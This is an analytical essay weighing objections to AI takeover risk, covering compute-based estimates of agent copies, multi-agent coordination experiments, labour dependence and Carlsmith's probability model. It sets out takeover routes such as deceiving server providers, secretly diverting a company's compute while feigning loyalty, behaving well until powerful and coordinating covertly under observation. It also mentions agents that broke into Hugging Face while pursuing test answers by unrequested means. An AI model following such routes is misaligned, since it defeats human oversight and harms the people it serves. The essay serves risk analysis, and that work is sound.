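Suppose a team needs 20 rounds of work to develop a new weapon, each with four weeks of design and four weeks of testing. The project takes 160 weeks. An AI that produces every design instantly cuts this to 80 weeks, and the remaining time is all testing. But if better simulations also cut the number of rounds from 20 to five, the project takes only 20 weeks. How far intelligence can replace experiments depends mostly on how well people or machines can simulate what is being tested. Engineers can simulate the airflow over a wing well, but nobody can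 yet simulate a whole human body accurately enough to replace drug trials.

AI experiments run on computers, so researchers don't have to wait for cells or organisms to grow, but a large training run can occupy thousands of chips for months. Researchers with ten times as many ideas but the same number of chips would have to leave most of the ideas untested. They can try ideas on small models first, though some that work on a small model fail on a large one.

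The need for experiments offers little protection against cyberweapons, which an AI can test on copies of its target. A new drone, sensor or pathogen would need physical tests, which require premises, materials and usually staff, who might realise what they were working on. An AI could avoid these obstacles if a government had assigned it to a weapons programme, because the government would pay for the tests and keep them secret. The need for experiments also would not stop an AI from using existing weapons.

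Industry would take longer to transform. A process that works in a laboratory still has to be adapted for a factory, and Thorstad notes that better hardware requires mines, plants, equipment and energy, which nobody could make thousands of times more efficient overnight. An AI that needed its own factories and robots to do without people would probably have to wait years for them.

### Slower takeovers

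None of these objections proves that research has a ceiling. But together they make it much less likely that a machine will improve itself within days and then suddenly take over with weapons nobody has seen before. That would require software research to accelerate without hitting a bottleneck and physical inventions to work with almost no testing. Anyone whose estimate of takeover risk rests mainly on this scenario should lower that estimate considerably.

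Slower takeovers are harder to dismiss. Thorstad recognises that arguments like Carlsmith's do not rely on an intelligence explosion, but he thinks anyone making them must also explain how AI systems would win against rivals who had time to prepare, and how abilities such as hacking and social influence could add up to a permanent loss of control. Both demands are fair. He also thinks that a more distant threat gives people less reason to act now. That point has lost much of its force since he wrote, because AI systems can now do a large share of the technical work in AI research, and dangerous systems could arrive soon without an explosion.

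AI's poor research judgement is currently the most important limit on its self-improvement, but it protects people less than it might seem to. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them rather than by working alone. In this arrangement, humans decide which ideas are worth pursuing and the models do much of the rest. Research that would make AI better at persuasion, planning or judgement can therefore go ahead long before any AI could do it unaided.

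## Coordination among many copies of human-level AI

Suppose AI research stalls and no system ever thinks better than a capable human. AI could still do most of the skilled work people do at a computer, but nobody would face an opponent able to outthink every human. This ceiling would not limit how fast AI systems work or how many of them people run.

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence:

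- Speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quotes his example of a simulated brain running ten thousand times as fast as a biological one, which could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon.
- Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. According to *Superintelligence 5*, it is especially good at tasks that people can split into parts, and it improves with more minds or better organisation.
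- Quality superintelligence does intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice.

Limiting AI to human-quality thinking rules out only the last of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, quality superintelligence. Groups of people have built nuclear weapons and run empires. Of the three forms, corporations are closest to collective superintelligence, according to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?*, though Bostrom reserved the term for something much more powerful than current human groups. AI can also win through speed and volume without thinking better, as its lead over the coached debaters showed.

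### Karnofsky's argument

Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that numbers could be enough:

1. Developers build a system that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do.
2. Training the system takes far more computing than running it, so the computing power that trained it can run a very large number of copies.
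3. The copies earn money to rent more hardware, and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they have.
4. They obtain servers that humans can't easily shut down, by recruiting people to rent them or by deceiving the company that runs them.
5. From this base they gather enough weapons, or control over other people's computers, to overpower humanity.

He assumes for the sake of argument that the AIs want to do this and cooperate. He compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

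Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that each running copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing used in training could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years. It could also run 317 million copies for a year each, and that number of copies is about 6% of the world's working-age population.

His arithmetic is correct, but his training figure of 10³⁰ operations is far above that of any known training run. The largest run that Epoch AI listed in July 2026 used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 2,000 times fewer. If each copy needed as much compute as he assumes, that amount would run only about 160,000 copies for a year. Training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, and at that rate they would reach 10³⁰ operations just under five years after the run Epoch listed.

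Karnofsky's figure for the computation needed to run a human-level AI looks reasonable. GPT-5 uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens (word fragments that the model reads and writes) on a task that takes a human an hour, according to Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025). Each token takes an estimated 100 to 600 billion operations, so an hour of human work takes between 10¹⁶ and 6 × 10¹⁷ operations. Karnofsky's figure is 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations per hour, towards the top of that range.

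Companies also own much more hardware than one training run uses. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could run enough top-tier agents to work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, the same chips could match the hours of 8 billion. Karnofsky's number could therefore be reached long before 2036, the date he assumed, although many companies would share the hardware.

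The quality of the work is further behind. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

### From chips to person-years

Epoch AI's 2025 estimate was that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, enough for about 10²⁵ operations a day. The example below uses that figure, an amount of computation per hour of work from Epoch AI's range, and an assumed speed.

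| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Computing power | 10²⁵ operations a day |
| Cost of an hour of human work | 250,000 tokens × 400 billion operations = 10¹⁷ operations |
| Work done each day | 10²⁵ / 10¹⁷ = 100 million hours |
| Speed of each agent | 4 hours of human work per hour |
| Agents running at once | 100 million / (24 × 4) ≈ 1 million |
| Work done each year | 36.5 billion hours ≈ 18 million person-years of 2,000 hours |

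A million agents do the work of 18 million people because each works four times as fast as a person and never stops. If they were twice as fast but used the same amount of computation for each task, the company could run only half as many, and their total output would stay the same.

The result is very uncertain. Epoch AI's own median was 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks the models can already do.

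Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) that the total capacity to run agents, across all AI chips sold to date, rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At the same rate, OpenAI's capacity would grow from 18 million person-years to 84 million in a year. According to a Russian trade-press report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Epoch AI expects growth to slow, and one leading chip system achieved only about half its calculated output when running a real model.

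### Copying, merging and sharing

Dwarkesh Patel argues in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) that people overlook the collective advantages of AI because they focus on how clever each system will be. A company can't hire a thousand engineers as good as its best one, but it can copy an excellent AI engineer, with all its skills and judgement, for the price of the computing. It can also copy a whole team that works well together. Copies of one AI chief executive could replace all the middle managers and review every decision.

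Patel also expects AI firms to merge what their copies learn. A central AI would send out specialised copies and absorb the knowledge they gained, whereas a human expert needs years to pass on a skill. Patel is only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work. Copying is the more likely part of the forecast, since companies already run many copies of their models. Merging would require a way to combine what thousands of copies have learned without damaging what the central model already knows.

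Patel points out that human shareholders would know no more about such a firm than they do now, while its AI managers would know everything about it. Employees would no longer have conflicting aims, but if their shared aim differed from the owners', no dissenting employee would warn the owners.

### Whether copies cooperate

Experiments show that copies of the same model don't necessarily cooperate. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, put ten copies of one model in a game and instructed them all to maximise the group's revenue. Each copy held some of 100 pieces of information and always had two tasks, each needing four pieces. It could ask the others for pieces it lacked, and sharing carried no penalty for the sender.

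A simple program that always asked, always shared and submitted finished work immediately completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many, teams of OpenAI's o3 17% and teams of GPT-4.1-mini 6%. Teams of o3-mini, a weaker model than o3, completed 50%. Across the eight models, general ability didn't predict how many tasks a team completed.

To find out why some teams did badly, Yadav and colleagues automated half of the exchange. o3 reached 95% of the program's total when software answered every request, but 15% when software made the requests and o3 only answered them. So o3 could do the work but withheld information, although it gained nothing by doing so. A small payment for sharing helped models that withheld information. Explicit instructions roughly doubled the output of models that struggled with the work itself.

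AIs plotting under human observation might have to coordinate without exchanging messages. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this with simple games in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. In one game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light for free, or spend 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. The players have no agreed code, so the best move is to remove the wall, which guarantees 5 points. But Gemini 3 Pro treated turning on the light as a natural signal for "cat", while GPT-5.2 treated it as a natural signal for "dog".

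As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, but only about 5% of the time when Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was an identical copy. Otherwise, it switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from the light. Gemini 3 Pro coordinated with itself because it always used the same code. A few sentences of shared advice against arbitrary codes led the agents to remove the wall consistently. Newer models are not reliably better, since GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

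Language models also coordinated poorly in other tests. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), they scored about 6% overall whether the tasks were easy, medium or hard. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) reports that models in groups overreacted and kept switching their choices when they had only partial information about one another.

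These are good reasons to lower an estimate that assumes present models work well together. They are weak evidence that the problem will last, because a small payment or a few sentences of advice removed much of it, and companies that sell teams of agents want to remove the rest. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had already worked together for months.

AIs that can cooperate might still have conflicting goals. Even identical copies are rivals if each wants a reward for itself. Some people expect AIs from many companies to balance one another, but Karnofsky argues that if the AIs coordinate against people, only their combined strength relative to humans matters. Whether they would coordinate is still in dispute. If a plot needs AIs from five developers and each independently has a 50% chance of joining, all five join only about 3% of the time, and any that refuse could warn people.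 The chance would be higher if similar training had given the AIs similar goals.

### The costs of a large group

Ten agents form 45 pairs, but a million form about 500 billion, too many for every agent to talk to every other. A hierarchy avoids most of this communication. With one supervisor for every ten agents at each level, a million workers need 111,111 supervisors, only 11% more agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) similarly reports that a fixed communication structure limits overhead in teams of AI agents.

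In practice, coordination overhead can cancel the benefit of a team. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes a study that tested seven popular multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks and found that teams often did barely better than a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) measured overheads of 58% to 515%, depending on how the team was organised. The structure with the lowest overhead amplified errors the most, by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 to 7.8 for the others.

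If a 515% overhead meant that each task took about six times as much computing, the 18 million person-years in the example would fall to 3 million. That is still more than the 2.1 million people who work for the world's largest employer. Some work, such as trying the same attack on thousands of companies, needs little coordination.

Another weakness of checking by copies is that they may all miss the same flaws. If three reviewers each miss 10% of flaws independently, a majority of them will miss only 2.8%, but three copies that miss the same flaws will still miss 10%. Defenders who find a trick that fools one copy could also use it on all the others, unless the AIs used several different models.

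Finally, the copies need hardware that people own. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. A few companies and governments could therefore switch off most of it. Karnofsky replies that the AIs would behave well until they had a safe base, which they might get by secretly using a company's servers while appearing to work for it. In the example, diverting 1% of the computing would provide about 180,000 person-years of work a year, nearly as much as Google's staff. This would work only if the owners didn't notice the diversion while the base still depended on their servers.

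### Which ceilings would stop it

Karnofsky already grants that AI may be no more capable than a capable human, so a limit at that level doesn't defeat his argument. The argument would fail if AI stayed well below that level in planning and strategy. More copies can do more of the work a system can already do, but a million agents that can't tell when a plan is failing will mostly produce failing plans.

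A low enough ceiling on reliability would also defeat the argument, even if the copies reasoned as well as people most of the time. A plan of 100 steps works only 37% of the time if each step has a 99% chance of success, and 90% of the time if each has a 99.9% chance. Extra copies can repeat a step that fails harmlessly, but in a secret operation they add to the risk of exposure. If each of a million agents has a one-in-a-million chance of revealing the plot on any day, at least one will probably reveal it on the first day, and almost certainly within a week. With 10,000 agents, the chance is only 1% a day. Customers also want reliable agents, so a critic would need a reason to think that developers will keep failing to build them.

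A cap on the number of copies would work only if it also limited their speed, because 5,000 copies running at a thousand times human speed would do as much thinking in an hour as 5 million people. Existing hardware can run far more than a few thousand copies, so the cap would have to come from policy. It would leave computing power idle, which Karnofsky, borrowing from Carl Shulman, calls "dry tinder". A single AI that hacked into or rented this hardware could start to multiply. Even if nobody could evade the cap, a few systems that think much better than people might still take over, so a critic who relies on small numbers also needs a limit on how well the systems think.

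## The objection that ability does not become power

A critic can grant that AI will surpass people at hacking, persuasion or research and still deny that this would put it in control. Narayanan and Kapoor take this position in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment and describe the worry as a causal chain in which more capable AI gains more power until people lose control of it. They propose no general ceiling on capability, so they want to break the chain by keeping capable systems from gaining much power.

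Objections of this kind are about things that every route to takeover might need, such as long-range planning, people's obedience or power stations that keep running. By the route test, an AI could never take over if it could never get something that every route needs.

### Long-range planning

Two computer scientists, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, make the objection about planning in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022). They accept for the sake of argument that AI will far outperform people in many fields and that someone may build an AI with long-term goals. But they expect its advantage to lie in short-term work, meaning work whose product people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. Nobody can confidently judge a ten-year strategy for a company or a country until someone has carried it out. Barak and Edelman think superior intelligence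 brings diminishing returns in strategy.

The main argument for this objection is that chaos, which also limits forecasting, makes extra skill useless beyond the point where events become unpredictable. A plan that depends on a long series of moves and countermoves can therefore win at chess but will usually fail in politics.

They also cite the average scores of Swedish men in various occupations on army entrance tests:

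| Occupation | Score (standard deviations above average) | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

Barak and Edelman argue that quick processing of information is not the key to leadership. If it were, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average. But the heads of large companies score lower than doctors, while earning three times as much. Among chief executives, though, scores rise with the size of the company, so ability may matter more when there is more to keep track of. And a difference of half a standard deviation between two people is a poor guide to a system that could read every document in a company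 each morning.

Barak and Edelman also expected training to hold AI back. Suppose a system gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end. It will earn the reward in 36% of tasks with 20 steps, but in only about one in 28,500 tasks with 200 steps, so on the longer tasks it will almost never get a reward to learn from.

Developers have made more progress than this argument suggests. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, reports that METR's time horizons rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026, and they have risen further since. If they keep growing at METR's latest rate, they will reach 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work, in a little over two years.

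However, METR's tasks have checkable answers, so even a 27-hour task counts as short-term work in Barak and Edelman's sense. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks like these and on open-ended ones. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, wrote in January 2026 that AI agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job and flexible long-term memory. She thinks this explains why they do worse on long, open-ended projects even where they beat experts at one-off tasks.

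This evidence supports Barak and Edelman's conclusion about present systems, but not their reason for it. Chaos limits people as much as machines and research cannot remove it, whereas poor memory affects only the machines and developers have every incentive to fix it. While that weakness lasts, it could block any route to takeover that requires years of planning against human opponents. If chaos were the only limit left, AI would plan about as well as people do, and an AI with other advantages could still take over, as Cortés did despite being only roughly his opponents' equal at planning. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay added that an AI needs to find only one elaborate strategy that works, while Barak and Edelman have to show that none does.

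Barak and Edelman's answer is that the AI wouldn't have other advantages for long, because people would be using AI too.

### People who use AI

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people acting with its help. People have always used tools to extend their abilities, which is why a modern engineer can do things that a hunter-gatherer with much the same brain could not. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) likewise objects that a rogue AI would have to beat people equipped with AI tools, not just unaided people.

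According to Barak and Edelman, a takeover argument must show that in several key domains *only* AIs with long-term goals will be powerful, so that anyone who used only short-term systems would fall far behind. Showing that a powerful AI with long-term goals will exist isn't enough. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run entirely by AI. If AI engineers make any firm ten times as productive, both firms gain equally, and the all-AI firm pulls ahead only if its chief executive is better or faster.

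An AI's greater speed could matter. If a project needs 50 decisions in sequence and a person takes a day over each, the firm spends 50 days waiting. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that when a person has to approve every action, usually either the person starts approving actions without really checking them or the firm loses to a less careful rival. They prefer looser forms of control, such as audits, automatic monitoring, cut-offs that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and giving each system only the access it needs.

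Chess shows that the human contribution can also run out. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and an engine consistently beat engines playing alone. Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the person would now add nothing. Cotra generalises from cases like this in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, and defines three milestones for any sector of the economy:

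- **Adequacy:** machines can produce at least something without people.
- **Parity:** removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people.
- **Supremacy:** removing the people would increase output.

Suppose people and AI together produce 100 units in a sector. The sector has reached adequacy if AI alone could produce even one unit, parity if AI alone could produce 30 and people alone only 25, and supremacy if AI alone could produce 105. Cotra guesses that AI research will reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. The objection stops applying at supremacy, because people working with AI can then no longer outperform AI alone and can do no better than defer to it.

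The objection also depends on the machines being loyal. Barak and Edelman think short-term systems are safe in this respect because training rewards them for one task at a time. GPT-3, an early language model, learned by predicting the next word of a text. If it had been maximizing its total score over a whole page, it could have written "blah" over and over, making a few bad predictions at the start so that the later ones would be perfect. It didn't, because training had scored each prediction separately.

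That is a good argument about GPT-3, but developers now also train agents on long tasks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face spent days pursuing test answers by a method nobody had asked them to use. Barak and Edelman acknowledge that training in short episodes might accidentally produce long-term goals, though they expect avoiding this to be easier than giving an AI the right long-term goals.

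People can protect themselves from a disloyal assistant if they can check its work. Checking is often much easier than discovering. Quantum mechanics, for example, took several scientific revolutions to find, but undergraduates learn it. Checking works for software and bridges, but less well for a strategy whose only justification is an enormous tree of possible moves. Barak and Edelman doubt that sensible company boards would follow such advice blindly, but a board might change its mind if its competitors were prospering by doing so.

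The objection therefore holds as long as people contribute something of their own and can rely on most of their AI systems. Both conditions could stop being true. Narayanan and Kapoor also explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, although losing control of it could matter most.

### Dependence on human labour

Even an AI that planned better than everyone else would need electricity, chips and repairs. In 2025 the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team's hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change, and asked whether an AI could use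 them to cause extinction, leaving aside whether it would try.

They concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team considered extinction through disease or very potent greenhouse gases possible but immensely hard to bring about. An AI would need all of the following:

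- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to carry on without people, because it would have to finish the job after society had started to collapse.

But takeover requires less than extinction. An AI that rules living people can use their labour, so it doesn't need the last ability on the list. It also doesn't need a goal of killing anyone. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* makes a similar criticism. It argues that those who seize power seldom kill everyone in the territory they want, and that once an AI had control, it would have all the time it needed for anything else.

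Cotra calls AI self-sufficient if it could keep running and multiplying after every human had died. It would need robots to maintain power stations, mine quartz, make chips and build more robots. In June 2026 she discussed the prospect with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, and their forecasts were far apart. The table summarises Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*

| | Cotra | Lee |
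|---|---|---|
| When AI becomes self-sufficient | More likely than not within 10 years | Median of 50 years; less than 10% within 20 years; 10–20% never |
| Main obstacle | Robots' ability to think, more than their bodies | Hands, durability, repair costs and unwritten knowledge |
| People needed when AI directs the work and robots do most of it | Possibly thousands | Far more, probably millions |

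Lee bases his view partly on a company whose delivery robots already worked well on pavements six years ago. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. He also thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on the unwritten knowledge needed for such work because it is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

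Some of the disagreement is about how many robots would be enough. Suppose manufacturers make 10,000 useful humanoid robots this year and double production every year. After ten years they will have made about 10 million. That could be enough if an AI civilisation needs a few million bodies, as Cotra suggests, but not if it needs the 100 million or more that Lee has in mind. If each robot wears out after a year, only about 5 million will still be working. Cotra also thinks very advanced AI might skip humanoid robots and invent tiny self-copying machines, but that would require rapid physical invention, which slow experiments make unlikely.

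Whether self-sufficiency matters for takeover is a separate question. Clark writes in *Import AI 462* that most extreme scenarios require an AI that no longer needs people, so progress towards one measures how much bargaining power people are losing. Cotra thinks AI could plausibly take over and keep firm control while people still did key physical jobs. Human dictators already rely on other people for jobs such as running power stations.

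People's bargaining power depends on how many of them the AI needs and whether they can act together. Suppose 100,000 people know how to run its power stations and chip factories. If it needs 60,000 of them, a strike by 40,001 will stop it, but if it needs only 1,000, stopping it takes a strike by 99,001. Bargaining power can shrink to almost nothing well before AI becomes self-sufficient, and Cotra warns that a small number of coerced people or willing defectors could then be enough to keep it running. She guesses that AI now depends on tens of millions of people.

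At that level, dependence on human labour is a strong protection. An AI that seized power today could hardly keep it if people stopped working for it, so they could still regain control. But an AI in power could have its workers build robots to replace them. The need for labour therefore delays a lasting takeover but does not rule it out. The delay would be a few years if Cotra is right and several decades if Lee is.

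### Authority

An AI that needs people has to get them to do what it wants, and the people who are best at getting others to do things are seldom the cleverest. A president commands an army because soldiers, officials and voters accept the authority of the office, and loses that command on leaving office, though no less intelligent. People would not trust an AI with an army just because it had been trained to write software. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, while Britain, which had many engineers like him, built an empire. On this view, intelligence makes societies powerful by helping their members cooperate, but it adds much less to the power of any one member.

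This is a good reason to doubt that a single brilliant system could gain power just by thinking inside a data centre, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI could come to use power that people already hold. A bank that lets a company's owner move its money with a password will let anyone else with the password do the same. A minister who signs whatever an AI adviser drafts is letting the AI use the ministry's authority.

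Money can also take the place of authority. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that an AI could steal from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and use the money to hire people. Contractors don't have to believe that their employer has a right to rule. But wages are worth something only while shops and banks accept the money, and police can arrest people who work for a known criminal. An AI could therefore hire a few thousand helpers more easily than it could buy the obedience of a country.

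Force might do that. The Observatory points out that the Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population. The example shows that a conqueror needs neither consent nor mass killing. But the death toll is a poor measure of the force involved, because a German army had already invaded, and the occupiers kept soldiers and police in the country for years. An AI would need human enforcers, who might change sides, or armed robots.

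A lack of legitimacy blocks an AI system's route to power only where money, deception and fear can't make up for it. It makes a sudden seizure of power by one system much less likely, but it does little to stop AI systems from gaining authority in the normal way, as companies promote them and governments rely on them. If firms run by AI outcompeted the rest, courts would enforce their contracts like any other firm's.

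### Handing power over

People might give AI control for profit or convenience. Sotala calls it "voluntary release" when people free an AI from its restrictions themselves. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues more broadly that people could lose their influence over society's main systems without a hostile AI or any single transformative advance in ability, because current trends and incentives already lead that way.

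An AI that is worse than people at a job can still replace them if it is cheaper. Suppose an employee costs $100 to do a job worth $200, and an AI costs $1 but does the job 10% less well. The employer gains $100 by using the employee and $179 by using the AI. If companies, ministries and armies all make this calculation, people could end up controlling very little. A ceiling on AI ability at the level of the best humans would not prevent this. Limits on planning or persuasion might not prevent it either, since nobody has to plan the outcome or persuade people to accept it.

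The process does need broad competence, because AI must be good enough at most jobs for employers to accept it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If AI stayed unreliable at open-ended work, people would keep the jobs that require judgement, which include most positions of authority.

Machines that faithfully served a few shareholders would not have taken over, and neither would a dictator's obedient AI. AI systems would have taken over if they had goals of their own and people could not get their positions back, for example because no person still knew how to run the power grid. A post on the AI Impacts blog treats unemployment and extinction from AI as basically the same issue, because people get fewer resources and less influence when more capable agents with different goals are present,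 and violence is only an extreme case of this.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organisations don't give a system important decisions until it has performed well on lesser ones. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly, no one would let it run a factory. They also argue that carelessness is bad for business. Waymo, which has been cautious, leads the companies developing driverless cars, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its driverless unit.

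Trials of this kind catch systems that misbehave openly but would miss an AI that behaved well until it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard that possibility as an engineering problem, which developers can address partly by examining a model's internals. A slow loss of influence also differs from a car crash, because no single event shows that something has gone wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the same difficulty with social media, where harms are hard to trace to a product and regulators have been slow to act.

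Their case for delay is stronger than their case that people will keep control. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines and reorganise the work. Kapoor and colleagues now call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they still expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly it has effects. Cotra expects much less delay within the AI industry. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption there by more than a couple of years, since AI companies already automate their own research as fast as they can.

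Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI and want societies to build more of it, but they do not want to preserve every bottleneck. They ask, for example, how regulators could speed up drug testing so that patients benefit sooner, because clinical trials limit how quickly AI can improve medicine. Such reforms could do a great deal of good, but they would also shorten the delay between ability and power.

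## How much each objection lowers a risk estimate

A shortage of robots might delay a takeover by decades, while a permanent weakness at planning could rule it out. To see how much such objections should change an estimate, a forecaster needs an argument with a probability for each step, such as the one Carlsmith gave in 2021. His numbers are no longer a current forecast, but they still show which step each objection affects and how much it changes the overall probability.

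### Carlsmith's six probabilities

Carlsmith gave these probabilities for the period up to 2070, each on the assumption that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | A reason he gave for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, makes plans and understands power | 65% | AI progress is hard to forecast |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | Collections of specialised systems might do the same work |
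| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | Training might remove most unwanted power-seeking |
| 4. Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller accidents would probably warn people first |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | People might still respond in time |
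| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AIs might create a good future |

The six probabilities multiply to 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounded to 5%. He would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all the premises. When he tried low and high figures for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. The sixth premise is about how bad the outcome would be, so the estimate for takeover alone is the product of the first five probabilities, 5.4%.

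By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%. Faster AI progress alone can hardly explain the increase, since even certainty about the first two premises would raise the product of the probabilities only to 9.9%. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), he gave a double-digit percentage chance that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic will destroy humanity's future. He gave no new figures for the separate premises either time.

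Other people's totals differ much more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, while LeCun thinks such a disaster is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton said anyone who gives a number like this is making a wild guess. A worked example is therefore more useful for showing how far an objection should move an estimate than for choosing the starting estimate.

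### Changing the inputs

The changed figures in the following examples are illustrative.

**No general superintelligence.** The risk estimate stays at 5.1% even if no machine will ever be generally superintelligent, because none of the six premises requires general superintelligence. The first requires superiority only at some tasks that bring power.

The proof could still matter to a forecaster whose 40% for the fifth premise came partly from imagining a machine that was better than people at everything. Suppose this forecaster saw a 50% chance of general superhumanity, with a 55% chance of disempowerment if it arrived and 25% if it didn't. Ruling out general superhumanity would lower the fifth premise from 40% to 25%, and the product to 3.2%. Kelly's and LeCun's objections to the idea of general intelligence don't justify this change, since both men expect machines to surpass people in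 a great many fields.

If AI could never become more persuasive than people, it would have fewer ways to turn a disaster into permanent control. Lowering the fifth premise's probability from 40% to 30% reduces the product to 3.9%. The example with four routes suggests a cut of roughly this size, because if four equally promising and independent routes together give a 40% chance, removing one leaves about 32%.

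But nobody has shown that the cap exists, and AI has already been more persuasive than champion debaters in text. A reader who gives the cap a 20% chance of being real should lower the probability of the fifth premise only to 38%, which brings the product to 4.9%. The cap also matters less to pessimists. If someone puts the fifth premise at 95% because each of the four routes would probably work, ruling out one lowers that only to about 89%.

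A limit on AI's research ability could make it less likely that anyone builds the dangerous systems by 2070, because AI does a growing share of the work of improving AI. Cutting the probability of the first premise from 65% to 30% lowers the overall risk estimate to 2.4%. This cut was easier to defend in 2021. AI has since proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and present systems may already meet the first premise. A limit on research would now affect the fifth premise more than the first, by making it harder for AI to invent weapons or remove its own weaknesses.

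**Ability does not become power.** Critics who make this objection dispute the fifth premise directly. If they lower its probability to 5%, the product falls to 0.6%, about an eighth of the original figure. This is by far the largest reduction from any of the four objections.

But Carlsmith's 40% already allows for some of their doubts. He wrote that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is very different from the disempowerment of humanity, and that people might act once they had seen damage on that scale. To justify 5%, a critic has to show that the obstacles are much stronger than Carlsmith assumed. An AI's need for human workers and its lack of legitimate authority justify lowering the estimate, but probably not by this much.

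A delay lowers a risk estimate more when the forecast covers a shorter period. Suppose AI can't hold on to power until robots can run power stations, which takes 30 years. The delay removes almost all the risk of a lasting takeover from a forecast for the next five years, but only part of it from a forecast to 2070. It may remove none from a forecast with no end date. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* found that worried and sceptical forecasters disagreed less with each other about longer periods, so some of the dispute over AI risk is about timing.

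### What a lower threshold costs

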